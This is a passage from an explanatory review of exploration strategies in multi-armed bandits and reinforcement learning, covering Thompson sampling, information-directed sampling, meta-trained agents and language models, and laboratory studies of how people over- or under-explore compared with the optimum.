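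Button 0 never pays more than 1/2, so it is never the best button. Russo and Van Roy point out that an agent using Thompson sampling or an upper confidence bound will therefore never press it. The agent tries the other buttons one at a time and, with 100 of them, presses 49.5 losing ones on average before finding the winner. A Bayes-optimal agent presses button 0 once and then collects 1 on every later press. Even an agent that cared only about the next payment would start with button 0, which pays about 0.026 on average, compared with 0.01 for each of the others.

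Many ways of getting information resemble button 0. A diagnostic test cures nobody, but it may help a doctor find the drug that will. If a doctor using Thompson sampling can choose only between the test and the drugs, and some drug is sure to do more good than the test, the doctor will never order the test. A doctor who maximises expected cures over many visits may order it first. So when people give up reward for information that brings no reward in itself, they depart from Thompson sampling and from simple optimism, but not necessarily from reward maximisation.

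In one version of another example from Russo and Van Roy, a prize of 1 is behind one of 1,024 doors. The agent may choose any number of doors at once, and if the prize is behind one of them, it receives the prize divided by the number of doors chosen. Choosing half of the doors has the same expected reward as choosing one, because the higher chance of winning offsets the smaller payment. It also shows the agent which half contains the prize, so the agent can locate the prize in ten tries by halving repeatedly. A Thompson sampler may need about a thousand tries, because it chooses a single door each time, as would be best if it knew where the prize was.

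### Information-directed sampling

Russo and Van Roy's remedy is information-directed sampling. Before each choice, the agent sets the probabilities of its actions to minimise the ratio

(expected regret of the next choice)² / (expected information gain about which action is best).

The information gain is how much the agent expects the entropy of its beliefs about the best action to fall. Pressing button 0 has an expected regret of 0.974 and removes all of the uncertainty, which is ln 100, or 4.6, so the ratio is 0.21. Pressing any other button has an expected regret of 0.99 and an expected information gain of only 0.056, for a ratio of 17.5, so the agent presses button 0.

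The agent values only information about which action is best. In another of Russo and Van Roy's examples, a shop wants a customer to leave with the product she likes most, and it can display as many products as it wants. Displaying everything is always best, so the shop has nothing useful to learn. An agent that placed a high enough value on any information about her tastes would remove her favourite product to find out what she liked second best, then remove that one too. Under information-directed sampling, the agent leaves everything on display, because knowing her full ranking would not change which display is best.

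When the agent chooses between the safe arm that pays 0.6 and the untried arm, the ratio is lowest if it tries the untried arm with probability 0.8, twice as often as under Thompson sampling. If the first pull fails, the probability falls to 0.08, half of Thompson sampling's 0.16. Qu and colleagues derive the same probabilities from a different aim, minimising the sum of the squares of each pull's expected regret over an endless run. In their simulations with one unknown and one known arm, the policy they derived had substantially lower regret than Thompson sampling.

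Neither method adjusts for a last pull, when trying the untried arm 80% of the time would lose 0.08, twice what the Thompson sampler loses. Russo and Van Roy describe information-directed sampling as a one-step substitute for a many-step problem that is too hard to solve. It outperformed Thompson sampling and upper confidence bounds in their simulations of standard bandits, but the ratio can take a lot of computation when there are many actions.

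### Learning to act well in any environment

Bandits and small decision processes allow an agent to repeat its experiments. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) drops that assumption. The agent may be in any of a countable set of environments, such as all those that a computer could simulate, and what happens next can depend on everything that has happened so far. The agent draws one environment from its posterior, follows the best policy for that environment until nearly all of the discounted future it was planning for has passed, and then draws again.

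They proved that this agent is asymptotically optimal in mean. This means that, in every environment in the set, the average gap between the agent's expected discounted future reward and what the best policy could expect from the same position approaches zero over time.

A Bayes-optimal agent has no such guarantee. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), credits Orseau with showing that in some computable environments it never comes to act optimally. It stops exploring once it expects exploration to lose more reward than it gains, as in the bandits where an agent settles on the wrong arm. Leike and colleagues add that a sufficiently bad prior can keep a Bayes-optimal agent on almost any poor policy that yields some reward.

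In one of their examples, an agent earns a steady reward of 1/2 by staying where it is. A path to something better may open at some unknown time and then stay open, or it may never open. The agent gives up a little reward each time it checks the path. A Thompson sampler keeps checking forever, though less and less often, because it always has some chance of drawing a world in which the path has just opened. A Bayes-optimal agent with a constant discount factor checks only a limited number of times. Each failed check rules out all the earlier opening times, and eventually the remaining probability is too small to justify another check, so the agent never finds out if the path opens later.

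The example also shows why the guarantee holds only in mean. If the path never opens, the Thompson sampler makes infinitely many useless checks, so the gap keeps reappearing, though ever more rarely. The agent also investigates only what might be part of the best policy, so it doesn't learn everything about its environment. An earlier agent, BayesExp, instead has phases in which it looks for as much information as possible.

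A reward maximiser should not always explore like a Thompson sampler. Leike and colleagues describe a bandit in which one arm is known to pay slightly less than 1, an unidentified arm pays 1, and the rest pay nothing. Suppose the known arm pays 0.99 and there are 100 others. A Thompson sampler never pulls the known arm, because some other arm is better in every possible world. It pulls 49.5 worthless arms on average, losing about 49 in reward compared with the known arm, and then gains 0.01 per pull. It needs about 4,900 more pulls to make up the loss. With a discount factor of 0.9, the Bayes-optimal agent takes the 0.99 every time and never learns which arm pays 1.

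Exploration can also be fatal. Leike and colleagues warn that asymptotic optimality, like R-max's guarantee, gives an agent no reason to avoid traps. An asymptotically optimal agent even has to explore every trap, in case one contains something valuable. To show that the Thompson sampler's regret per step approaches zero, Leike and colleagues had to assume that the agent can recover from its mistakes.

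For example, suppose the forager is 99% sure that the unfamiliar mushroom is deadly. If she uses Thompson sampling and draws again each day, she has a 1% chance each time of drawing a world in which it is safe, and then she eats it. She learns nothing by leaving it alone, so the chance stays the same, and the probability that she eats it within 100 days is 63%. The Bayes-optimal forager leaves it alone and never learns whether it is safe.

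## Agents trained on reward alone: does exploration appear?

People worked out UCB1, Thompson sampling and the Gittins index by hand. Researchers can instead train an agent on many different tasks, reward it only for its results, and see whether it learns to explore. This is usually called meta-reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent may practise in one maze until it knows where the reward is, whereas a meta-reinforcement learning agent gets a short time in each of thousands of mazes, so it needs a good way to search mazes it has never seen.

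The agent is usually a neural network with a memory. Within a task, its weights (the numbers that determine how it responds) stay fixed, and it adapts only by remembering its actions and the rewards it received. Over many tasks, a training algorithm adjusts the weights to raise the total reward. The trained network is therefore a learning rule, like UCB1, but produced by training instead of designed by hand. RL², a standard method from 2016, uses a recurrent network, which carries an internal state from each step to the next.

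### Why reward should be enough in principle

The designer draws each training task at random from some distribution, which acts as the agent's prior. Suppose the tasks are bandits with success rates drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Among the arms that succeed on their first pull, two-thirds also succeed on their second, because arms with high success rates are more likely to succeed on the first. Bayes' rule gives the same fraction. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) uses this match between training frequencies and Bayes' rule to explain how a network can learn to behave as if it updated a posterior, without explicitly calculating one.

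The argument extends to whole policies. Training maximises total reward averaged over tasks, which is also the value of a policy in a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process. If the network can represent the best policy and training finds it, that policy is Bayes-optimal for the distribution of training tasks.

An agent trained on a different target explores differently. Ortega and colleagues also describe how to train a Thompson sampler by teaching the network to predict what an expert who knows the task would do. If arm A is best in 70% of the tasks that fit the agent's record, the network learns to choose A 70% of the time.

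Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) tested the prediction on problems with known solutions in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*. They trained recurrent networks on four kinds of two-armed bandit, with 20 pulls per task and a discount factor of 0.95. After 100 million training steps, the networks earned almost exactly the same reward as agents that followed the Gittins index. Ten training runs began differently but converged on very similar behaviour.

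On success-or-failure bandits, Mikulik and colleagues could also accurately translate a network's internal state into the counts of successes and failures on each arm, but translating the counts into the internal state sometimes failed. They suspect the networks also kept unnecessary details, such as the order of the results.

The match in reward doesn't prove that the two agents explored in the same way, since different choices can earn similar totals. The Gittins index is also exactly optimal only for an endless run, not for 20 pulls. Training wasn't based purely on reward either, because the objective included a small term for the randomness of the network's choices. *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (2025) later compared RL² on two-armed bandits with a network that also learns to predict its observations. The error in translating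 each network's compressed state into Bayesian beliefs was 0.054 for RL² and 0.018 for the predictive network.

### A transformer trained only to exploit

In *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, Rentschler and Roberts (2025) investigated when an agent trained only to maximise reward will explore. They proposed three conditions: the task repeats, so early information stays useful; the agent remembers earlier results; and training gives early actions credit for later rewards. They then removed each condition in turn.

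Their agent was a transformer, a network that reads its recent history as a sequence of small units called tokens. They trained Llama 3.2, a language model with 3 billion parameters, to estimate the value of each action. In the bandit tests, the agent chose among three arms, and each pull either succeeded or failed. The arms' success rates had a fixed probability of changing after each pull, so each set of rates lasted for a block of random length. On their scale, random choice scores 0 and an all-knowing agent scores 1.

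| Mean block length | Trained agent | Thompson sampling | Best-looking arm, with some random pulls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.704 | 0.614 | 0.499 |
| 10 | 0.509 | 0.339 | 0.354 |
| 3 | 0.325 | 0.092 | 0.147 |
| 1 | 0.043 | −0.066 | −0.083 |

The agent in the first row could remember 1,024 tokens. With 256 tokens it scored 0.792 and with 64 it scored 0.547, but with 32 its score fell to −0.052. The bandit results barely changed when training counted only the current pull's reward, with no long-term credit.

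Rentschler and Roberts also used Frozen Lake, a small gridworld in which the agent has to reach a goal without falling into a hole and earns more if it gets there sooner. The grid stays the same for a block of attempts, or episodes. With a mean block length of 30 and 1,024 tokens of memory, the agent scored 0.670. The score fell to −0.050 when each block lasted one episode, and to 0.120 when memory was cut to 256 tokens. Long-term credit did matter in this task, as the score fell to 0.408 when training counted only the current episode's reward.

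They conclude that exploration can emerge from reward maximisation if the task repeats and the agent has enough memory. They suggest "pseudo-Thompson sampling" as an explanation for the bandit result without long-term credit. The transformer's estimates would vary with its history much like random draws from a distribution of possible rewards, so choosing the highest estimate would resemble Thompson sampling. They acknowledge that they have no theoretical proof of this mechanism.

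### How much the experiment shows

Rentschler and Roberts define exploration as choosing actions in order to gain information, but they measure it mainly by reward. Reward can't show whether an agent is exploring when the block length is 1, because each bandit then lasts for a single pull and no policy can score above 0 on average. Thompson sampling, which explores just as much on a last pull as on any other, also scored about 0. The agent's fall to 0.043 therefore shows that information had become useless, but it doesn't show that the agent had stopped seeking it. Similarly, an agent that can't remember results can't use them to earn more reward, however much it explores.

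A high bandit score is weak evidence too, because an agent can do fairly well with three similar arms without valuing information. Suppose it has a uniform prior and always takes the arm with the highest estimate. If its first pull fails, that arm's estimate drops to 1/3, below the 1/2 estimate for an untried arm, so the agent switches and gives up no expected reward. This may partly explain why removing long-term credit made so little difference.

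Rentschler and Roberts report, as evidence for pseudo-Thompson sampling, that the agent's choices varied across repeated runs at first and became more consistent as it saw more results. But before each test they filled the agent's memory with random play, which differed from run to run. An agent that always chose the arm with the highest estimated reward could show the same pattern if the random play broke ties between arms that looked equally good at the start. They also don't specify whether the random play came from the same task as the test. If it did, the agent already had information about the arms when the test began.

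*Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, such a transformer's choice probabilities in a success-or-failure bandit depend only on how often it has pulled each arm and the total reward from each. This result alone doesn't show that the transformer uses Thompson sampling, a form of posterior sampling, because the choices of UCB1 and the Gittins index depend on the same numbers.

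A more serious problem is that Rentschler and Roberts generated all the training data by choosing actions uniformly at random. The data therefore contained informative actions of every kind, including those that lost reward at first, so the agent could learn their value without ever choosing them. The experiment can't show that an agent trained on reward would have gathered such data by itself. The network had also learned from a large body of human text before training on reward.

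The gridworld provides the best evidence that the agent learned to explore for later reward. Each episode starts from the same square, so an agent carries nothing but knowledge from one episode to the next. If it scores better when training counts reward from later episodes, the most likely reason is that it learned to gather information early. The agent still explored unevenly. In the first three episodes on one grid, it spent 85% of its steps on the starting square and the square below it. In some runs it never found the goal, and in others it found the goal by chance and stopped exploring.

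On this evidence, reward with no exploration bonus can be enough to train an agent that explores usefully, if someone else supplies varied experience.

### When training teaches an agent not to explore

In *First-Explore, then Exploit*, Norman and Clune (2023) trained agents that had to gather their own experience on a bandit where exploring means giving up immediate reward. One arm always gives a reward of 0.5. The others give 0 on average, but the best of them usually gives well over 0.5. Over 100 pulls, an agent should test several arms and then stay with the best.

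RL² earned 56.1 on average, while Thompson sampling earned 123.3 and UCB1 116.8. In four of five training runs, RL² learned to take the sure arm on every pull, for a total of exactly 50. When Norman and Clune reduced the sure arm's reward to 0, RL² learned to explore and did well, so the network was capable of exploring, but the early loss of reward had stopped it from learning to.

A trial has value only if the agent uses the result, and an untrained network doesn't yet know how. Take the earlier two-pull example, with a safe arm that pays 0.55 and an untried arm that pays 0.50 on average. Suppose the agent tries the unknown arm first, then responds correctly to the result with probability q and otherwise makes its second choice at random. Its expected total is

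0.5 + 0.525 + 0.083q,

compared with 1.1 for taking the safe arm twice. The trial is worthwhile only if q is above 0.9. Until then, training lowers the agent's tendency to explore, which also leaves it with fewer results from which to learn the correct response.

Norman and Clune found the same problem in two harder settings. In one, the agent moves around a dark grid where two-thirds of the hidden prizes are negative. In the other, it navigates a maze with three visible targets, each of which gives a reward of 1 with 30% probability and −1 otherwise. RL² earned 0.2 in the grid and 0 in the maze, where it learned to spin on the spot. HyperX, which adds a temporary intrinsic reward for novelty during training, earned −0.2 in the grid and 0.07 in the maze.

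First-Explore trains two policies. The exploit policy learns to maximise reward in the current episode. The explore policy learns to increase the reward the exploit policy earns afterwards, regardless of any reward lost while exploring. After training, a search finds how many episodes to explore before switching to the exploit policy. First-Explore earned 127.7 in the bandit, 2.0 in the grid and 0.47 in the maze, where the score cannot exceed 0.64.

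The explore policy receives no reward for novelty or surprise, so extrinsic reward is still the only training signal. The separation changes which actions get credit for which rewards. Its drawback is that an explore policy that ignores losses may also ignore danger. Norman and Clune give the example of a robot cook that damages the kitchen while trying out a recipe.

Exploration can fail to develop even when exploring doesn't lower the agent's score. Liu, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices*, set aside the first episode of each task for exploration and scored only the later episodes. They call the difficulty of learning to explore a chicken-and-egg problem. A robot cook has a reason to look for the ingredients only if it can already cook with them, but it can't learn to cook until it finds them.

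In one of their gridworlds, coloured buses lead to different places in each task, and a map shows where each bus goes. After a million training steps, two methods that trained exploration and exploitation together were still ignoring the map and walking to the goal. They earned no more than the best agent that never explores. Ideal Thompson sampling would also ignore the map, just as it never presses button 0 in Russo and Van Roy's example.

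Liu and colleagues' method, DREAM, solved this task. During training, it gives the exploiting policy a label that identifies each task, so this policy can learn before the explorer explores well. DREAM learns which information in the label helps to earn the extrinsic reward, then gives the explorer an intrinsic reward for finding only that information.

These results are consistent with the proof that a reward maximiser explores, because the proof describes the best policy and these agents never reached it. That failure also helps explain why Rentschler and Roberts got a better result. Their random data kept including the results of actions that a network might have stopped taking if its own choices had generated the training data.

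### Language models from 2025 and 2026

The same difficulty has appeared when training language models. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) warns that training on total reward can leave an agent with "locally greedy behavior". *When Greedy Wins* (2025) studies language models trained on bandits and reports an "emergent exploitation bias" in its subtitle. The training signals included raw rewards, the regret of each choice and agreement with an upper-confidence-bound rule.

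*Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) argues that ordinary reinforcement learning often gives language agents a fixed policy that explores poorly in a new task, while training over many tasks encourages them to explore first and exploit later.

Designers can also stop counting the reward from early attempts. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reflection for Agentic Search* (2026) describes a search agent with this option, under which only later attempts affect its training. This removes the immediate penalty that stopped RL² from exploring in Norman and Clune's bandit, but it doesn't remove the chicken-and-egg problem. The option follows a 2018 method, a version of which was one of the two methods that ignored the map in Liu and colleagues' test.

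### Networks and people on the same bandit

*Recurrent Neural Network Exploration Strategies During Reinforcement Learning Depend on Network Capacity* (Flimm, Tuzsus and colleagues, 2025) compared 180 recurrent networks with 31 people. Both chose among four arms whose payoffs drifted, so an arm that had been poor could become the best. The networks trained on 50,000 games of 300 choices each, without the extra term for randomness that Mikulik and colleagues had used. They came in six sizes, from 48 to 576 hidden units, the elements that hold a network's internal state.

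Flimm and colleagues measured directed exploration, choosing options because they are uncertain, by fitting a model that adds a bonus for uncertainty to each arm's estimated payoff. A bonus of 1 means one extra point of uncertainty (in standard deviation) attracts the agent as much as one extra point of expected payoff.

| | Largest networks | People |
|---|---|---|
| Average regret over the game | 1,209 | 1,390 |
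| Choices that switched to another arm | 12.9% | 29% |
| Average uncertainty bonus | 0.80 | 1.48 |

Only the largest networks had a bonus clearly above zero. All six sizes trained for the same reward, so the objective alone didn't determine whether a network used directed exploration. The network also needed enough capacity, as the argument for Bayes-optimal training assumes. The measure is indirect, though, because a network can behave as if it added a bonus without computing one.

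The difference in switching was clear, but the data were inconclusive about whether people and the largest networks differed in regret or in the size of the bonus. People who gave more weight to uncertainty tended to switch more often, and those who gave it the most weight did worse than those who gave it a moderate amount. Flimm and colleagues suggest that people may have been curious, or may have switched in search of a pattern linking the arms. There was no such pattern, and the networks had 50,000 games to learn that, far more practice than any participant had.

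## How much people explore compared with the optimum

A trained network only approximates the best way to play a bandit task. If the task is small enough, researchers can instead calculate the best choice at every point and count how often people depart from it.

### Calculating the optimum for a laboratory task

Researchers usually compute the optimum by backward induction, as in the two-pull and three-pull examples, but with a computer. Steyvers, Lee and Wagenmakers (2008), in *A Bayesian analysis of human decision-making on bandit problems*, applied this method to games with four arms and 15 pulls. The arms all have the same prior, so it doesn't matter which arm has which record, and the computer has to consider only 35,876 distinct situations.

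If a game has the same chance of ending after every round, the Gittins index gives the best choice. Hudja and Woods (2025), in *Strategies in the multi-armed bandit*, ran some games that had a 96% chance of continuing after each round. They approximated the indices very closely, then simulated a million games to estimate how often an optimal player would explore.

Both calculations need a prior. Steyvers and colleagues describe a player with four arms and two pulls left. She has never tried the first arm. The second has one success and one failure, the third has two successes and three failures, and the fourth has a single failure. If she thinks good arms are at least as common as bad ones, she should pull the untried arm. If she thinks most arms are very poor, she should pull the third, and for beliefs in between she should pull the second. Only the fourth arm is wrong under every prior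 they considered. An experimenter who assumes the wrong prior could mistake an optimal choice for too much or too little exploration.

Steyvers and colleagues also distinguish between judging a player's choices and judging her winnings. She can always follow the best procedure, but her winnings depend partly on luck. If one player's choices succeed 60% of the time and another's 55%, they average 9 and 8.25 successes over 15 pulls, but the weaker player still gets more successes in about a third of games. Comparing each choice with the best one available removes most of the effect of luck.

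### Many small mistakes

Steyvers and colleagues had 451 people play 20 of these games each, as part of a week of psychological tests at the University of Amsterdam. The participants' winnings lay between those of an optimal player and someone choosing at random, and overlapped considerably with both.

To find out where the losses came from, Steyvers and colleagues calculated what the best choice would have earned in every position that participants reached. The totals were very similar to those of a player who chose optimally from the start. The losses therefore probably came from poor choices on many separate pulls, since one early mistake had not usually ruined the game.

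Steyvers and colleagues then tested whether different priors could explain the choices. They fitted a model of an optimal player to each participant's choices, allowing for occasional slips and for differences in how good the player expected the arms to be and how sure the player was. Even with this flexibility, the model fitted best for only about a quarter of the participants. A rule based only on the latest result fitted better for about half.

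Different priors therefore explain some of the apparent mistakes, but probably not most of them. However, the optimal model assumed that success rates stay fixed throughout a game. A participant who suspected that the rates could change would have had reason to give more weight to the latest result, and none of the four models compared represented an optimal player with that belief.

### When people stop searching

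*An Experimental Analysis of the Two-Armed Bandit Program* (Banks, Olson and Porter, 1997) compared two kinds of bandit with no fixed end. In one, only one arm was uncertain, and the best policy always took the value of information into account. In the other, both arms were uncertain, but the best choice was always the arm with the higher expected immediate reward.

The second case arises, for example, when every arm is either good or bad, with one success rate for all good arms and a lower one for all bad arms. An arm's expected reward and its Gittins index then both rise with the probability that it is good, so they rank the arms in the same order. A player can therefore learn a great deal without giving up immediate reward.

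Participants switched arms at different points in the two games, and the difference was in the direction the theory predicts. Many individuals' switching points also shifted over time, which the theory does not predict, but the combination of decision rules that best explained the overall data was consistent with it. People seem to respond to whether information is worth gathering, even if they don't calculate its value exactly.

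Zhang, Lee and Munro looked at the timing more closely in *Human and Optimal Exploration and Exploitation in Bandit Problems*. Ten participants each played 300 two-armed games of 8 or 16 pulls. Zhang and colleagues counted a choice as searching if the player took the arm with fewer successes and fewer failures. An optimal player searches at first, then settles on the better-known arm and rarely goes back. In the 8-pull games, this switch comes at about the fifth pull if good arms are common, the fourth if all success rates are equally likely and the third if good arms are scarce.

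Most participants also switched only once, but not always at the best time. One searched much longer than most others in every condition. Another switched at almost the same pull whether good arms were common or scarce. An average across people can therefore hide individuals who err in opposite directions.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that people in longer experiments may keep sampling worse arms because they think the success rates could change. They consider this less likely in games as short as theirs, but didn't test it.

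Song, Bnaya and Ma (2019) removed some of these complications in *Sources of Suboptimality in a Minimalistic Explore–Exploit Task*. The player knows how many days her trip will last, and each day she either returns to the best restaurant she has found or tries a new one. A restaurant she returns to is exactly as good as before. The optimal player explores more when her best find is poor and when more days remain. She switches to exploitation at most once, for the same reason that an optimal agent never leaves a safe arm it has chosen.

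To see how the number of days matters, suppose that restaurants' quality is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. With n days left and a best find of b, returning every day is worth nb. Trying one new restaurant and then returning to the better of the two is worth

1/2 + (n − 1)(1 + b²)/2.

The two are equal when b = √n / (√n + 1). The player should therefore keep exploring until she finds a restaurant better than 0.75 if nine days are left, 0.667 if four are left and 0.5 on the last day.

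Song and colleagues tested 49 people in a laboratory and 143 online. Neither a constant bias towards one option nor random error could explain how they departed from the optimum. They seemed to stop exploring when their best find passed a threshold, which fell as the proportion of the trip remaining shrank. An optimal player's threshold depends instead on the number of days left.

Someone who goes by the proportion of the trip remaining uses the same threshold halfway through an 8-day trip, with four days left, as halfway through an 18-day trip, with nine left. The optimal thresholds are 0.667 and 0.75 respectively. She explores too much on the short trip if her threshold is above 0.667 and too little on the long one if it is below 0.75, so she must make at least one of these errors. If she already knows how restaurants vary, unusual patience or impatience wouldn't justify her rule, because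 the days already past don't affect what she can still gain by exploring.

### Exploring too often, and in the wrong place

Hudja and Woods give the clearest evidence of over-exploration. They recruited 215 American college students online, and each played 30 games of one type. They paid each student 50 cents for every success in one randomly chosen game. They explained in the instructions that every success rate was equally likely, so the students knew the prior.

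The table counts a choice as exploration if the player took an arm whose expected immediate reward was not the highest. It leaves out situations where any arms were tied.

| Game | Exploration by an optimal player | Exploration by participants | Optimal player chose the truly best arm | Participants chose the truly best arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 arms, random end | 3% | 18% | 82% | 73% |
| 3 arms, random end | 6% | 25% | 72% | 63% |
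| 2 arms, 25 pulls | 3% | 19% | 80% | 70% |
| 3 arms, 25 pulls | 6% | 30% | 69% | 59% |

The participants explored about four to six times as often as an optimal player would, yet found the best arm less often. Like an optimal player, they explored less as a game went on. But in the two-armed game with 25 pulls, they still explored on 16% of choices after the tenth pull, compared with an optimal rate of 2%.

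Random mistakes could produce some of this extra exploration, but Hudja and Woods calculate that an otherwise optimal player would have to choose at random on at least a third of pulls to explore as much as the participants did.

Ties provide a cleaner test, because when two arms have the same expected reward, an optimal player prefers the less familiar one on every pull but the last. When arms were tied in the two-armed games, participants chose the less familiar arm less than 20% of the time if they had not just pulled it. Although they gave up expected reward too often in other choices, they missed chances to gain useful information without giving up any.

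The sums at stake in a tie can be small. Suppose one arm has one success and one failure, the other has three of each, and two pulls remain. Starting with the less familiar arm yields 1.050 successes on average, compared with 1.028 for the other, a difference worth about one cent. That might be too little to make someone switch arms. Hudja and Woods found, even after allowing for the results from each arm, that participants tended to repeat their last choice.

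Greater patience would give a player a reason to explore more, but it would also make her favour the less familiar arm in a tie. If she believes that success rates change, an arm becomes more uncertain while she neglects it, which makes it more informative to try, but she should also expect an arm that had been unusually good to have become worse. Hudja and Woods didn't test these beliefs separately, although they explained the rules and paid participants for correct answers to questions about the rules.

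People also misdirected their exploration in an earlier experiment, reported in *Sequential Choice Under Ambiguity* (Meyer and Shi, 1995). Participants chose repeatedly between two imaginary airlines, trying to get as many punctual departures as possible over a fixed number of trips. They knew one airline's chance of leaving on time and could learn the other's only by flying with it. Compared with an optimal player, they experimented too little with promising airlines and too much with unpromising ones.

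A traveller's prior beliefs could produce both errors. If she firmly believes that most airlines are about average, a few good flights won't raise her estimate of an airline enough, and a few bad ones won't lower it enough. She will then give up too soon on good airlines and persist too long with bad ones, even if she neither likes nor dislikes exploring. To distinguish this from a mistake in planning, an experimenter would have to measure each traveller's beliefs or estimate them from her choices, as Steyvers and colleagues did.

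### Why people sometimes explore too little

Anderson's *Behavioral Models of Strategies in Multi-Armed Bandit Problems* (2001) investigated several explanations for under-exploration in three experiments. In the first, trying an arm had no separate cost, and payoffs varied equally around each arm's average. Participants seemed to understand that information had value but still explored less than the optimum, so neither search costs nor ordinary risk aversion could be the main reason. Hudja and Woods criticise this experiment because the payoffs came from a different distribution than the one participants had reason to expect, which makes the size of the shortfall hard to interpret.

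In the second experiment, participants stated the sure payment they considered equivalent to each arm, in effect reporting their own Gittins indices. Anderson used these reports to test whether people gave immediate payoffs too much weight relative to all later ones. Such impatience would reduce exploration, but the model assumes that its degree is constant, and the degree needed to explain the answers changed over time. Anderson concluded that impatience was probably not the main reason why people explored too little.

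The third experiment tested ambiguity aversion, a dislike of not knowing an arm's average payoff. It differs from risk aversion, which can apply even when a person knows all the odds. An ambiguity-averse player might treat an untried arm as if it had already produced one success and two failures. With two pulls left, she would then try it only if the safe arm paid less than 0.429, compared with 0.556 for a reward maximiser with a uniform prior.

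An ambiguity-averse player could make the same choices as someone who confidently expects bad arms. But the pessimist has little reason to pay to learn an arm's true average, while the ambiguity-averse player may pay a lot to remove the uncertainty she dislikes. Anderson (2012) showed that ambiguity-averse players have lower Gittins indices than the optimum but will pay more for information.

In the third experiment, participants reported indices that were too low and were willing to pay too much for information about the arms, as ambiguity aversion predicts. But their errors changed only with the length of the game, when they should also have changed with the average and spread of the possible success rates. Anderson therefore suggested that mental shortcuts also played a part.

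If ambiguity aversion is part of the explanation, it counts against the reward-only account in two ways. Some people give up expected reward to avoid an uncertain option, and they also pay more for an answer than it can earn them. The second behaviour resembles curiosity as Berlyne described it, a discomfort from not knowing enough. Exploration can still be systematic under ambiguity aversion. Cohen and Treetanthiploet (2019) proved in *Gittins' theorem under uncertainty* that a version of the Gittins index still gives optimal choices for an uncertainty-averse agent facing independent arms, under a somewhat relaxed definition of optimality.

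People can also stay too long with an option whose payoff is falling. In *Ageing is associated with exaggerated overstaying in foraging behaviour* (2025), participants collected rewards that arrived more slowly the longer they stayed. The best time to leave ranged from 2.05 to 7.5 seconds, depending on the initial reward rate and how quickly it fell. Participants stayed longer when the best leaving time was later, but most stayed too long and lost a substantial amount of reward. They may have expected worse conditions after leaving, so this result alone doesn't show that they disliked exploration.

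### Rare successes and rare disasters

People can explore too little in one task and too much in another that differs only in how the payoffs are distributed. In *On the Decision to Explore New Alternatives*, Teodorescu and Erev (2014) let participants choose repeatedly between familiar and new options. Participants explored too little when new options usually disappointed but were worthwhile on average because of rare large gains, and too much when new options usually paid off but were harmful on average because of rare large losses. Their choices followed the most common result more closely than the average payoff.

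Limited experience could cause both errors. If one new option in 20 has a large payoff, someone who tries ten has about a 60% chance of finding none. Someone that unlucky might reasonably conclude that exploring isn't worthwhile. A person who hasn't yet met a rare disaster may also have no reason to expect one. Participants who don't know the odds in advance can make worse choices than an informed player and still be acting sensibly given their beliefs.

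### Three common tasks, and one where exploring did not pay

Researchers can also fit a model to people's choices and calculate which model settings would have earned the most. In *Model-based exploration is measurable across tasks but not linked to personality*, Witte, Thalmann and Schulz (2025) did this for three widely used bandit tasks. They analysed data from 236 people, 175 of whom completed the tasks again six weeks later.

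One of their measures, value-guided exploration, is the weight a person gives to the difference between the arms' estimated payoffs. Despite its name, a higher value generally means that the person chooses the better-looking arm more consistently. In all three tasks, people were typically slightly below the level that would have earned the most, which fits Hudja and Woods's finding that people choose worse-looking arms too often.

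The results for directed exploration varied by task:

| Task | Effect of directed exploration on earnings | What participants did |
|---|---|---|
| Restless bandit: four arms, all changing throughout 200 pulls | Large increase | Avoided uncertain arms |
| Two-armed bandit: ten pulls per game, with some arms changing | Slight increase | Favoured uncertain arms overall, but avoided them after five pulls |
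| Horizon task: two stable arms, with one or six free choices | None | Little or no preference for the uncertain arm with six choices left |

In the restless bandit, impatience could have made checking uncertain arms less valuable, but it couldn't have made information harmful. The avoidance could be explained by a belief that neglected arms get worse, or by a habit of repeating the last choice, since players are usually less uncertain about an arm they have just pulled. Witte and colleagues' model of this task included only estimated payoffs and uncertainty, so such a habit might have shown up in it as avoidance of uncertainty. Flimm and colleagues found that people favoured uncertain arms in another four-armed bandit with changing payoffs, which is another reason not to treat avoidance as settled.

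Researchers have used the Horizon task as evidence that people seek information when they can use it. The experimenter dictates participants' first four choices, and can arrange for them to learn more about one arm than the other. Participants then have either one free choice or six. A reward maximiser can use new information only in the games with six, so researchers usually measure directed exploration as the difference between the two conditions.

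Witte and colleagues found this difference. But in the six-choice condition alone, participants only slightly preferred the less familiar arm in the first session and showed no clear preference in the second. The difference arose mainly because participants avoided that arm when they had one choice left and avoided it less when they had six. This avoidance with one choice left might reflect ambiguity aversion.

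Choosing the less familiar arm didn't help in this version of the task, because the four forced choices had already provided enough information. In the games Witte and colleagues used, trying that arm on the first of six free choices never changed which arm appeared better. In a set of games they examined from an earlier study with noisier payoffs, the extra information changed which arm appeared better in 12.5% of the relevant games and improved that estimate in only 9.3%.

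So a person's score for directed exploration in the Horizon task doesn't show how well she uses information to earn reward, or whether she explores too little. If her exploring turned out to be useless, that doesn't prove she was seeking information for its own sake. She didn't know in advance that the next result would leave the ranking unchanged, and she may have been applying a rule that works well elsewhere. To distinguish these possibilities, an experimenter would need to know how likely she thought the result was to change her mind.

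Witte and colleagues changed the task in ways that could affect this comparison. They used 80 games instead of the original 160 and did not display earlier results, so participants had to remember them. People with better working memory tended to score higher on both kinds of exploration. Directed exploration in these bandits was a poor guide to how curious people said they were, since its correlation with a questionnaire about curiosity and exploration was only 0.15 and not statistically significant.

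## The rules people use when they explore

Two people can explore equally often but follow different rules. One may add a bonus to whichever option she knows least about, which psychologists call directed exploration. The other may choose inconsistently and sometimes pick the worse-looking option by chance, which they call random exploration. The algorithm UCB1 uses directed exploration and Thompson sampling uses random exploration, although an optimal player does not need to randomise.

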